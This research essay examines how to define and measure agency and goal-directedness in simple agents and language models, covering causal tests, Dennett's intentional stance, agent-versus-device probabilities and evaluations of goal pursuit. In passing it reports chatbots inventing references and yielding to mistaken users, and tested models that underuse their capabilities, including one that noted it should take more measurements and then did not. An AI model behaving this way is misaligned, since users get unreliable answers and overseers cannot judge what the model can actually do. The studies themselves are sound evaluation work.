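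Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

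and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes, so that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only a quarter of the time. Choosing right now gives a chance of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so a mouse that has learned about the new ice will choose left. If it does, this is evidence that it chooses directions for the sake of where they lead.

Two further interventions help identify the mouse's goal. If an experimenter gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter instead makes its position independent of its choice, it no longer has a reason to adapt even when the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that varies one feature of a system at a time to identify which variables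 are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy.

The result still depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the experimenter left out the cheese, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as its goal. In a post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

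### The programmer's part and the part of training

A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

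The same reasoning applies to a boid. Suppose a fault reverses its steering, so that a request to accelerate left pushes it right. The boid will keep making the same requests while the flock scatters. Reynolds would have noticed and corrected the code, much as he started ranking the requests when averaging them sent boids into walls. Reynolds, not the boid, adapted the rules to their effects, so on this definition the agency lies in the boid and its programmer together.

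This is plausible for simple devices. If someone sets a mousetrap and goes to bed, we say she caught the mouse, even though she was asleep when the trap closed. But under this definition, a bacterium, the enactivists' standard example of an agent, might qualify only together with its evolution. If sugar became poisonous, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming toward it, and natural selection would change the response only over generations.

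Kenton and colleagues also say that the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the trained policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. A chatbot's weights are also fixed after training. If the people who rated its answers had preferred blunt ones, training would have produced a blunter chatbot. But the finished chatbot doesn't become blunter when its users' tastes change, unless something in the context reflects the change.

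That exception matters because a language model can adapt to what it reads. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's classification of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models in the last and highest group because the models learn from human writing in pretraining and can learn more from a prompt. For example, if a user explains that the command "north" leads south in a certain game, a chatbot can change its commands without any change to its weights.

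Whether this counts as a change in the chatbot's policy depends on the level of abstraction, as Menace's adaptability did. To judge whether the chatbot chooses commands for their effects, the most useful rule to track is the one that maps game positions to commands, and that rule has changed.

A chatbot answering one message can adapt only to what that message contains, whereas a tool loop can also adapt when the results of its actions change. An experimenter could test this by secretly swapping the commands that archive and restore a file. If a user then asks for an archived file, a loop that tries the restore command, finds the file still missing and then tries the archive command has adapted to the swap. The experimenter could then make both commands do nothing. If the loop kept preferring the archive command however often it failed, its preference would no longer look like a response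 to results.

Training would still have produced the model's ability to learn from failed commands, much as evolution produced ours. The test would add evidence that the loop itself, and not only its makers, can adjust its actions based on their effects.

### Three walkers that move alike

Grace Kind's *Levels of Agency Demo* (2024) is an interactive web page that shows how little one run can reveal about a simulated figure's program. Three figures each start to the left of some food and move right in exactly the same way until they reach it, but their programs differ. The first figure's program always returns "right", whatever the situation. The second figure moves toward the food, and the third plans a route to it.

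The differences appear when the visitor changes the environment. If the visitor moves the food, the first figure misses it and the other two still reach it. If a wall is in the way, the second figure gets stuck and the third goes around it. Kind concludes that the first probably shouldn't count as an agent and that the third has much more agency than the second. One has to read the code or change the environment to discover these differences.

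The demonstration shows that systems can behave identically on one occasion and still differ in agency. It doesn't show that they could behave identically in every situation and still differ, since a wall was enough to make the last two figures behave differently. It also suggests that the result of Kenton and colleagues' test can depend on which change is made. The third figure adapts when a wall changes where a move leads, but if the commands for left and right were swapped, it would presumably walk away from the food like the others, unless its program could detect the swap. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly treat adaptation as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how many kinds of change a system can handle.

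Two systems that would behave identically in every situation are a harder case. Suppose a programmer replaced the third figure's planner with a table that lists the right move for every possible layout. On a five-by-five grid, the figure can be in any of 25 cells, the food in any of the other 24, and each of the remaining 23 may or may not contain a wall, so the table would need 25 × 24 × 2²³ rows, or about five billion. The programmer could fill it in by running the planner once for each layout. Nobody could then tell the table-driven figure from the original by watching them.

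Some researchers think that the internal difference would still matter. Albantakis evolved small neural networks in simulation to follow a path on which symbols marked the turns. Of 150 networks, 97 completed every path, with varied internal wiring. On one version of the 2008 measure, networks evolved for the same task scored almost the same. They scored about 0 bits if the symbols had fixed meanings, and about 1 bit if the meanings changed between trials, so that remembering them helped. She also calculated a causal version of the measure, which considers how each network would respond if set to each of its possible states. Those scores differed considerably within each task. She concludes that systems that behave equivalently can differ widely in autonomy.

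It is less clear that they would differ in agency. The planner compares routes when it moves, while the table stores the results of comparisons the planner made earlier. This may not make the table's choices any less its own, since someone who has memorized the way to work still acts when she turns left at the bank, though she no longer compares routes either. She differs from the table in practice because she can work out a new route when the road closes. The table can't do this for any change its programmer left out, but the planner may be able to if its program can take the change into account.

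A single answer from a chatbot provides about as much evidence as the first run of Kind's demonstration. A model that correctly answers a well-known puzzle may have worked out the answer or may be repeating it from its training text. We can test this by changing the numbers in the puzzle or adding a condition that makes the usual answer wrong, just as we can move the food or build a wall in the demonstration.

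## Whether describing a system as an agent helps predict it

A visitor to Kind's demonstration can predict that the third figure will go around the wall by supposing that it wants the food, without reading its program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a test on such predictions. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what such an agent would do in its place, and see how often the system does it.

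### Three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances:

- **Physical stance:** predict from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature.
- **Design stance:** assume that every part does the job its designers gave it, and follow the program.
- **Intentional stance:** assume that the computer will make the most rational move, given the goal of winning and the information it has.

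The physical stance would always work in principle, but nobody could trace the electricity through every component, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that typing will do nothing because the machine is unplugged. The design stance is easier, but Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Someone playing against such a computer is left with the intentional stance, which seldom predicts the exact move but reduces the number of likely ones. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

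To use the intentional stance on something new, we first attribute the beliefs it ought to have, roughly the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. We then attribute the desires it ought to have and predict that it will act rationally on both. The method fails when the system is badly designed and so doesn't act rationally.

The three stances suit some systems better than others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why by comparing descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a thrown stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is colder than the set value, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the set value" are about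 equally simple and predict much the same behaviour.

Their third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence. The same is true of a strong chess program. On this approach, a system can be a good candidate for agency even if it doesn't plan.

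Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but says they have little content. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is about heat in particular. Suppose an engineer adds an eye that recognizes shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and a way to buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs unchanged, and it makes more sense to say that its beliefs are about this room. Dennett thinks the thermostat and a person differ in how rich their connections to the world are, so he needs no dividing line between them.

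### Forecasts for a boid and a chatbot

Describing a boid as having goals adds little for anyone who knows its rules, because the design stance already works almost perfectly. Anyone who knows the rules, the weights and the state of the flock can calculate where every boid will be at the next tick. Saying that a boid "wants to stay with the flock" is shorter, but it gives only rough predictions, and wrong ones for a boid that has lost its flock.

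For a viewer who sees only the screen, however, the goal description is useful, because she can use it to predict that the flock will close up again after splitting around a pillar. It becomes more useful if an animator has stored a target point in the program, because she can then know where the flock is going without any calculation.

A chatbot is closer to the chess computer. Its weights and the procedure for sampling tokens form a complete device description, but nobody can use them to predict a reply without running the model. People instead use one of two shorter descriptions, which lead to different predictions.

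| Situation | "It predicts text" | "It is trying to help" |
|---|---|---|
| A user with a 7:15 train, twenty minutes from the station, asks when to leave | Something that people often write after such a question | A time before 6:55 |
| A user asks for a source on an obscure subject | Something that looks like a reference, real or not | A real reference, or an admission that it knows of none |
| A user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken | Something that often follows a complaint, perhaps an apology | A polite defence of the answer |

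In the first case, assuming that the chatbot "is trying to help" gives the more precise prediction, and for a modern chatbot that prediction is nearly always right. The assumption is less reliable in the other two cases, because chatbots have sometimes invented references and given in to users who were wrong.

We can repair either description. "It predicts what a helpful assistant would write" also leads us to expect a time before 6:55, but only once we work out what a helpful assistant would do, so we are taking the intentional stance toward the character that the model portrays. Someone who has seen a chatbot give in to a mistaken user could likewise say that it is trying to please people, which is still a goal. With enough repairs, either kind of description will fit anything, so a fair comparison has to penalize each description for the repairs it needs.

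The intentional stance is probably most useful for the tool loop, because a loop produces a long series of events connected by its goal, whereas a chatbot answering one message produces only one reply to predict. If a user asks a loop to fix a program, we can't say which files it will open or in what order, but we can predict that it will look for the fault, try again if the first repair fails, and stop when the program works. Dennett regards being able to predict behavior without such details as a strength of the stance. If a minister confessed to being a foreign spy, we could predict that the government would suspend him and that newspapers would print editorials about it, though we couldn't predict any sentence in them.

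### The probability that a system is an agent

Orseau and colleagues make the comparison mathematically. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs. A device description is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description specifies a goal, and the observer works out which outputs would best achieve it.

The observer allows many descriptions of each kind and gives each a weight, so that the weights within each kind add up to 1. Let M_d be the weighted average of the probabilities that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and let M_g be the same average for the goals. The observer starts by thinking that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device. The probability that it is an agent and behaves as observed is therefore ½M_g, and the probability that it is a device and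 does so is ½M_d. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Vague descriptions do badly under this formula, because a description that would fit almost any behaviour has to spread its probability over all of it, leaving little for what the system actually did.

Orseau and colleagues tried out the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which an experimenter could steer a yellow triangle along any path. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The devices were rules that determined each move from the triangle's last move and what was in the cell ahead. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

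| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Directly to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Straight on, turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then toward another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

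The long detour still looked like an agent's because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would have explained even less well how the triangle got there. The path that changed direction counted as an agent's only because the researchers let agents switch goals, with a probability that fell over time. Without goal switching, the agent score was 92.14, and the device description would have scored better.

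For the random path, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description. The formula only compares the two descriptions with each other, so a high probability for one doesn't mean it predicts well.

### One walk worked out

In one example, a grid walker starts in open space with a target five cells to its right and five cells up. It reaches the target by moving right five times and then up five times. Its last move before these ten was also to the right.

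Orseau and colleagues do not assume that agents are perfect. An agent chooses one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If T is the number of moves and T₊ the number that were among the best, the probability of the walk given one goal is

(1/b₁) × (1/b₂) × … × (1/b_T) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T₊)]

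For a move that was among the best, b is the number of best moves available at that step. For any other move, b is the number of moves that were not among the best. C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose T₊ steps out of T.

If we count only the goal of reaching this target, M_g has three factors:

- 1/4, the weight of this goal, because there are four possible goals.
- 1/32, because right and up were equally good at each of the first five steps, so the agent had a choice of two. After that, only up was best.
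- 1/11, because T + 1 = 11 and C(10, 10) = 1.

Their product is 1/1408. The other three goals would raise M_g slightly.

For devices, the observer groups the steps by context, meaning the last move together with the contents of the cell ahead. If the walker was in a context n times and made the four possible moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, that context contributes

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

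The walk involves three contexts:

- Last move right, empty cell ahead: six times, with five moves right and one up. The factor is 3! × 5! × 1! / 9! = 1/504.
- Last move up, empty cell ahead: three times, all followed by a move up. The factor is 3! × 3! / 6! = 1/20.
- Last move up, target ahead: once, followed by a move up. The factor is 3! × 1! / 4! = 1/4.

M_d is therefore 1/504 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 1/40,320, and the probability that the walker is an agent is

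(1/1408) / (1/1408 + 1/40,320) = 40,320 / 41,728 ≈ 0.97

Much of the difference comes from the walker's turn at the sixth step, when its last move and the empty cell ahead were the same as at the first five. The turn is easy to explain if the walker is an agent that had gone far enough to the right, but nothing explains it if the walker is a device that registers only those two facts. If it had moved right a sixth time, the first factor would have been 1/84 instead of 1/504.

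Now suppose another walker goes right ten times along an empty row and passes all four targets. They stand in a column five cells ahead, two above the row and two below. For each target, the first five moves are among the best, with two good options each time. The sixth is one of three bad options, because the walker should have turned, and each of the last four is one of two. Since C(10, 5) = 252, the probability of the walk given any one of these goals is

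1/2⁵ × 1/3 × 1/2⁴ × 1/11 × 1/252 = 1/4,257,792

All four goals give the same figure, so M_g is also 1/4,257,792. The device description needs only one context, with ten moves to the right, so M_d is 3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286. The probability that this walker is an agent is about 0.00007.

### Goal-directedness as a degree

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but does not consider devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

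The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system may pursue a goal badly, so the method needs a model of behaviour for every level of success. For each average utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, because that policy assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. They then pick the one that best predicts the system's actual policy π:

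MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( ln π*(D | o) − ln (1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D. |D| is the number of options in a decision, o is what the system observes when it decides, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The maximum is over the model policies π*.

In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or right, and it goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best model also assigns probability 0.8 to the mouse going toward the cheese, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

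MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we double every utility, and that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since we can predict its movements from the cheese's position just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on such a score if we want to tell avoidance from pursuit.

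The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, because a larger problem provides more evidence. One choice between two directions allows a score of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, while ten choices among four moves allow up to 10 ln 4, or about 13.9. Comparing the scores of a mouse and a grid walker is therefore not very informative unless the two face similar problems.

Because MEG leaves out devices, it can also give a very simple system a high score. Suppose a thermostat can turn the heating on or off at each reading, and one of these choices always brings the room closer to the set temperature. A working thermostat always makes that choice, so it scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. The score shows that the goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour, but it does not take into account that a one-line rule would predict it equally well.

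### How much depends on the descriptions allowed

The first walker's probability of 0.97 depends on the list of four goals. If the observer had allowed 400 equally weighted goals, and none of the additional ones fitted the walk at all well, M_g would have been 1/140,800 and the probability would have fallen to about 0.22. It would have been almost the same if the observer had kept the four goals but thought beforehand that only one walker in a hundred was an agent.

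The result depends just as much on which devices the observer considers. The devices in the experiment could not count their steps. Suppose the observer adds one that can, which follows the rule "five right, then five up", and gives it a weight of 1/100. This rule predicts the walk with certainty, so M_d rises to just over 1/100 and the probability that the walker is an agent drops to about 0.07. As with Kind's three figures, the observer would have to move the target to tell the agent description from the device description.

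In the experiment with the walls, the agent description lost partly because "avoid walls" was not among the four goals. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that this goal is tempting, but think the behaviour seems less like an agent's once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That is plausible, but the reported scores compare the rule with wanting a balloon, not with wanting to avoid walls.

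One could avoid these choices by allowing every device that a computer could run and giving each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. Orseau and colleagues note that one of these programs is a general planner that can imitate any agent once someone adds the goal to it. Describing an agent as a device therefore never adds more than the planner's fixed length to the description, and beyond a certain point further observation can't strengthen the case for agency. They could also penalize programs that take a long time to run, which would reduce the planner's weight. But then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the planning in agent descriptions isn't penalized, so they suggest penalizing long goals twice as heavily. Each of these adjustments is reasonable, but the observer doesn't have to make any of them, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their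 definition of agency relative.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) raises a deeper doubt. It assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, so lack of evidence is no longer a problem. The observer then looks for imaginary environments, each with an event that counts as success, in which this behaviour would maximise the chance of succeeding at least once. Each environment describes what the system could believe and want.

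McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one description of this kind. If the system is deterministic, there is even an environment in which its behaviour is the single best option, because any other behaviour would have no chance of success. A thrown stone, for example, could be described as believing that it will fail forever if it leaves its parabola. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), therefore questions whether an approach like that of Orseau and colleagues can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

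Even when a description is sensible, other descriptions may predict exactly the same behaviour. In an example from the first of these papers, an agent needs to succeed only once. After its first step, there is a 0.9 chance that it has already succeeded and is in place X, and a 0.1 chance that it has failed and is in place Y. It cannot tell which place it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring the first in Y. B is the best choice because a second success is worth nothing. We could say that the agent believes it is in Y, although it is nine times more likely to be in X, or that it knows the odds and cares only about the first success. Observing its behaviour would not favour either description.

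Dennett had already considered a similar case to the stone. He suggests that a lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett rejects the description because we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same objection works for the stone, because we have to know its path before we can describe the environment in which only that path avoids failure. A description of such a goal is at least as long as the device description it was meant to replace.

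So the proof rules out any test based only on whether some goal fits the behaviour. A test could still measure how much a goal simplifies the description, but McGregor and colleagues say their framework lacks a crucial part, a way to tell which descriptions are more natural or useful. Simplicity also depends on the language in which the observer writes the descriptions, so a boundary between agents and devices based on simplicity will move when the language changes.

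### How readily people see goals

People watching a simulation don't calculate whether describing it as an agent helps predict it. In *A Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed people a film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, only one of the 34 viewers described the film in purely geometrical terms. Nearly all the others saw the triangles fight, and most saw the large triangle chase the disc. They almost always said that the shapes moved the door, and never that the door moved the shapes.

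Later films suggest that the effect does not depend on one particular design. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* introduced 32 new colour films and tested them on 66 people. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* describes related work in which various simple shapes took 13 to 23 seconds to convey stories other than fights.

These results should make us cautious about our impressions of boids and chatbots. People can see anger in cardboard triangles, so the impression that a flock wants something is weak evidence that it does. Chatbots can give this impression more easily because they speak in the first person. But the experiments do not show that the intentional stance predicts badly, because Heider and Simmel asked viewers to interpret what they had already seen, not to predict what would happen next. To test prediction, one could stop the film halfway and ask viewers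 where the disc will go. Those who saw a chase might well do better than those who saw only moving shapes, because a person moved the cut-outs and may have had a chase in mind.

### Whether predictability is agency or evidence of it

The cut-outs raise the question of what a successful prediction would prove. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires, and so is an agent, simply by having behaviour that is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. List instead treats this predictability as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not itself the ability to drive. Similarly, he says, the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity is real.

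Dennett argued in 1981 that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed if we did is an objective fact. He was trying to correct the impression that agency depends on the observer, which his 1971 paper had encouraged by saying that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. The blog post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* takes Dennett's view to mean that we should stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given what we know about it.

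Dennett defends the objectivity of these facts with an example about Martians so intelligent that they can predict human behaviour from physics alone. To them, we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They watch a stockbroker order shares by telephone and predict every movement of his fingers. But unless they also see him as placing an order, they miss that countless other movements, by him or anyone else, would have had the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not the Martians need it to predict his behaviour.

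The same argument counters the objection that a clever enough engineer could predict a chess program without referring to its goals. It gives less support for treating a boid as an agent, because once we know the boid's rules, describing it as wanting things seems to reveal no further pattern in its flight.

List's reading has an advantage when a prediction succeeds for the wrong reason. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. Thinking this way helped the electrician protect a water pump, and Dennett accepts that treating lightning as an agent works a little. List can say that physics explains the lightning better, so the success is poor evidence of agency. He can also say that a chase in the film is good evidence of an agent, but that the agent is whoever moved the triangle. Dennett could reply that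 the cut-out alone does not fit the pattern, because the filmed triangle would take the same path if someone had blocked the door. He could add that the system that would respond to a blocked door includes the person who moves the cut-outs.

The two views differ more over systems that behave identically in every situation, such as the planning walker and the walker with a table of five billion moves. Both walkers have the same beliefs and desires by Dennett's criterion, because the same goal predicts their behavior equally well. List can treat their internal workings as further evidence, and could conclude that only one of them is an agent.

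On the evidential reading, a chatbot's purposes may still belong to the people who wrote its training text, as Barandiaran and Almendros hold, just as the chase may belong to the person who moved the triangle. But that person chose every movement in the film, whereas nobody who wrote the training text knew about this user's 7:15 train. The more often "it is trying to help" correctly predicts what the chatbot does in situations no writer foresaw, the less the writers' purposes can explain that success.

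## Measuring goal pursuit in language models

A prediction based on a goal can fail for two reasons. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the cheapest of forty flights and it names the third cheapest. It may have compared all forty and made a mistake, or it may have compared only ten. The answer is the same in both cases, but only the second gives us a reason to doubt that the chatbot was pursuing the goal.

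A measure based only on results can't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of motivation. On the measure MacDermott and colleagues propose, a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time can get the same score whether its other choices come from poor eyesight or from a lack of interest in cheese. To separate the two, we need to know what the system could have achieved if it had fully used its abilities.

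### What a model does and what it could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build this comparison into their definition. They take goal-directedness to be a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_capable is the average result the model would get if it used its capabilities fully. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as it could, so a model with poor abilities can still score 1.

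The tasks involve stacking blocks. Suppose three blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high, and the goal is to build the highest possible tower from two of them. Random choices give towers of 14, 16 or 18 cm, with an average of 16. If a model's abilities should produce an average of 17.8 cm and its towers average 17.2, its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the expected gain, 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

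Finding R_capable is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues divide each task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it did each subtask as well as it did in isolation. In the tower task, the model isn't given the blocks' heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They first have the model estimate the height of a single block and record how far off it is. The simulation then adds errors of this size to the heights of all the blocks, picks the two with the greatest resulting heights, and records how high a tower they make.

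If a model measures a 10 cm block and a 9 cm block once each, it will put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block reduces this to about 1%.

In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears. In the fourth, it has to do all of this and measure the blocks as well. Each of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

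Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities, usually because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Inability is a poor explanation, since the model could take more measurements and had written that it probably should.

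Everitt and colleagues also tested whether the models did worse simply because larger tasks produce longer contexts. When the Gemini models completed the subtasks one after another in a single context, they generally did better than on the whole task, so context length was not the main cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved when told to "really go for it" but still performed below its abilities.

A model may score low because it is pursuing a different goal, so a low score does not show that it lacks goals. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with taking twenty measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to measure pursuit of the goal stated in the prompt. Their method also requires a task that divides neatly into subtasks.

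Newer models have replaced all eight that were tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash already came close to full scores, and two readers of the forum post *GDM paper*, by Everitt and Shah, agreed that the benchmark seemed saturated. Finding a shortfall in a current model, if there is one, would probably require harder tasks.

### A language model as a grid walker

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model control a walker on a grid, then examined the model's internal representations. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the walker and the goal, and replied with one move up, down, left or right.

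The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells on each side. Each size came in six wall densities, from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers generated ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended when the walker reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path. The researchers used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest paths and check whether each move was among the best available.

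The walker did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The share of its moves that were among the best fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. We would expect this decline from a walker that pursues the goal with limited ability, though a walker that gave up more easily on hard grids might show it too.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without making them harder, by rotating them 90 degrees, reflecting them, swapping rows with columns, and exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any of their measures. The walker is therefore unlike the first figure in Kind's demonstration, which always moves right and would miss the food in a mirror image of its world.

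They also added keys to some grids, with these results:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Moves among the best | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key present but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | Not applicable |

When the walker needed the key, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. This shows that it can take an intermediate step toward a goal, but it did not have to work out that the step was needed, because the prompt included the rule that it must pick up the key before opening a door.

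### Why the walker went for a useless key

In the grids with a key but no door, about 3% of moves were not among the best, and 75% of those went toward the key. Moves wasted on the key were therefore only about 2% of all moves, but they still need an explanation. The walker might have had a second goal, followed a habit from its training text, or made random mistakes.

Random mistakes are the weakest explanation of the results. Some stray moves will approach the key by accident, especially if the key lies away from the goal, so we would need to know how often the walker strays toward the same cell when it is empty. The grids with two paths are better evidence because the two paths are equally long. A walker that ignored the key should choose the path with the key about half the time, not 67% of the time.

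Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may move toward a useless key because keys usually mean progress in games, and it was trained on a lot of text about games. The prompt probably strengthened this association, since it explained how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door. The researchers had also set the model to a low reasoning effort, which made it less likely to detect that the key was useless. One could test this explanation by calling the object a pebble and removing the instructions about doors. If the model then ignored the object, the original wording had drawn the model to the key.

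If the key were a second goal, we would expect the walker to pursue it flexibly. It would go around a wall to reach the key, follow it to a new position, and take a longer route to the exit to get it. The experiments did not test these behaviors. But the walker left the key behind in 83% of the runs without a door, so the key was at most a weak goal.

A method from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, could help to separate a consistent pull from an occasional lapse. They run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

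error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct behaviour, and variance is how much that behaviour changes from run to run. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while one that fails differently each time has high variance.

The walker's overall 17% rate of picking up the useless key doesn't show how much of its error is bias and how much is variance. Suppose we count taking the key as an error of 1 and leaving it as 0. If the walker had a 17% chance of taking the key on every grid, bias² would be 0.17² ≈ 0.03 and the variance would be 0.17 × 0.83 ≈ 0.14, so variance would make up 83% of the error. That would suggest an occasional distraction. If instead it always took the key on 17% of the grids and never on the others, all the error would be bias, which would suggest that certain layouts reliably drew the walker off course.

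Hägele and colleagues applied their method to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all since replaced by newer models. On science questions and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. If this also holds for current models, a model that goes wrong after hundreds of rounds of tool use is more likely to be acting erratically than steadily pursuing a goal of its own. But a system can fail erratically and still have a goal, just as a beginner at archery aims at the centre of the target even though her arrows land all over it.

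### What the probes found inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. Arghal and colleagues gave their probe the activations and the coordinates of a cell, and trained it to predict whether that cell contained the walker, the goal, a wall or open space. They could then run the probe on every cell and draw the map that the activations seemed to contain.

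The best probe identified around 70% of the cells correctly. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, got fewer than 40% right. The maps were blurred because the probe usually labelled the goal's true cell correctly but also labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal. But its top prediction for the position of the walker or the goal was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

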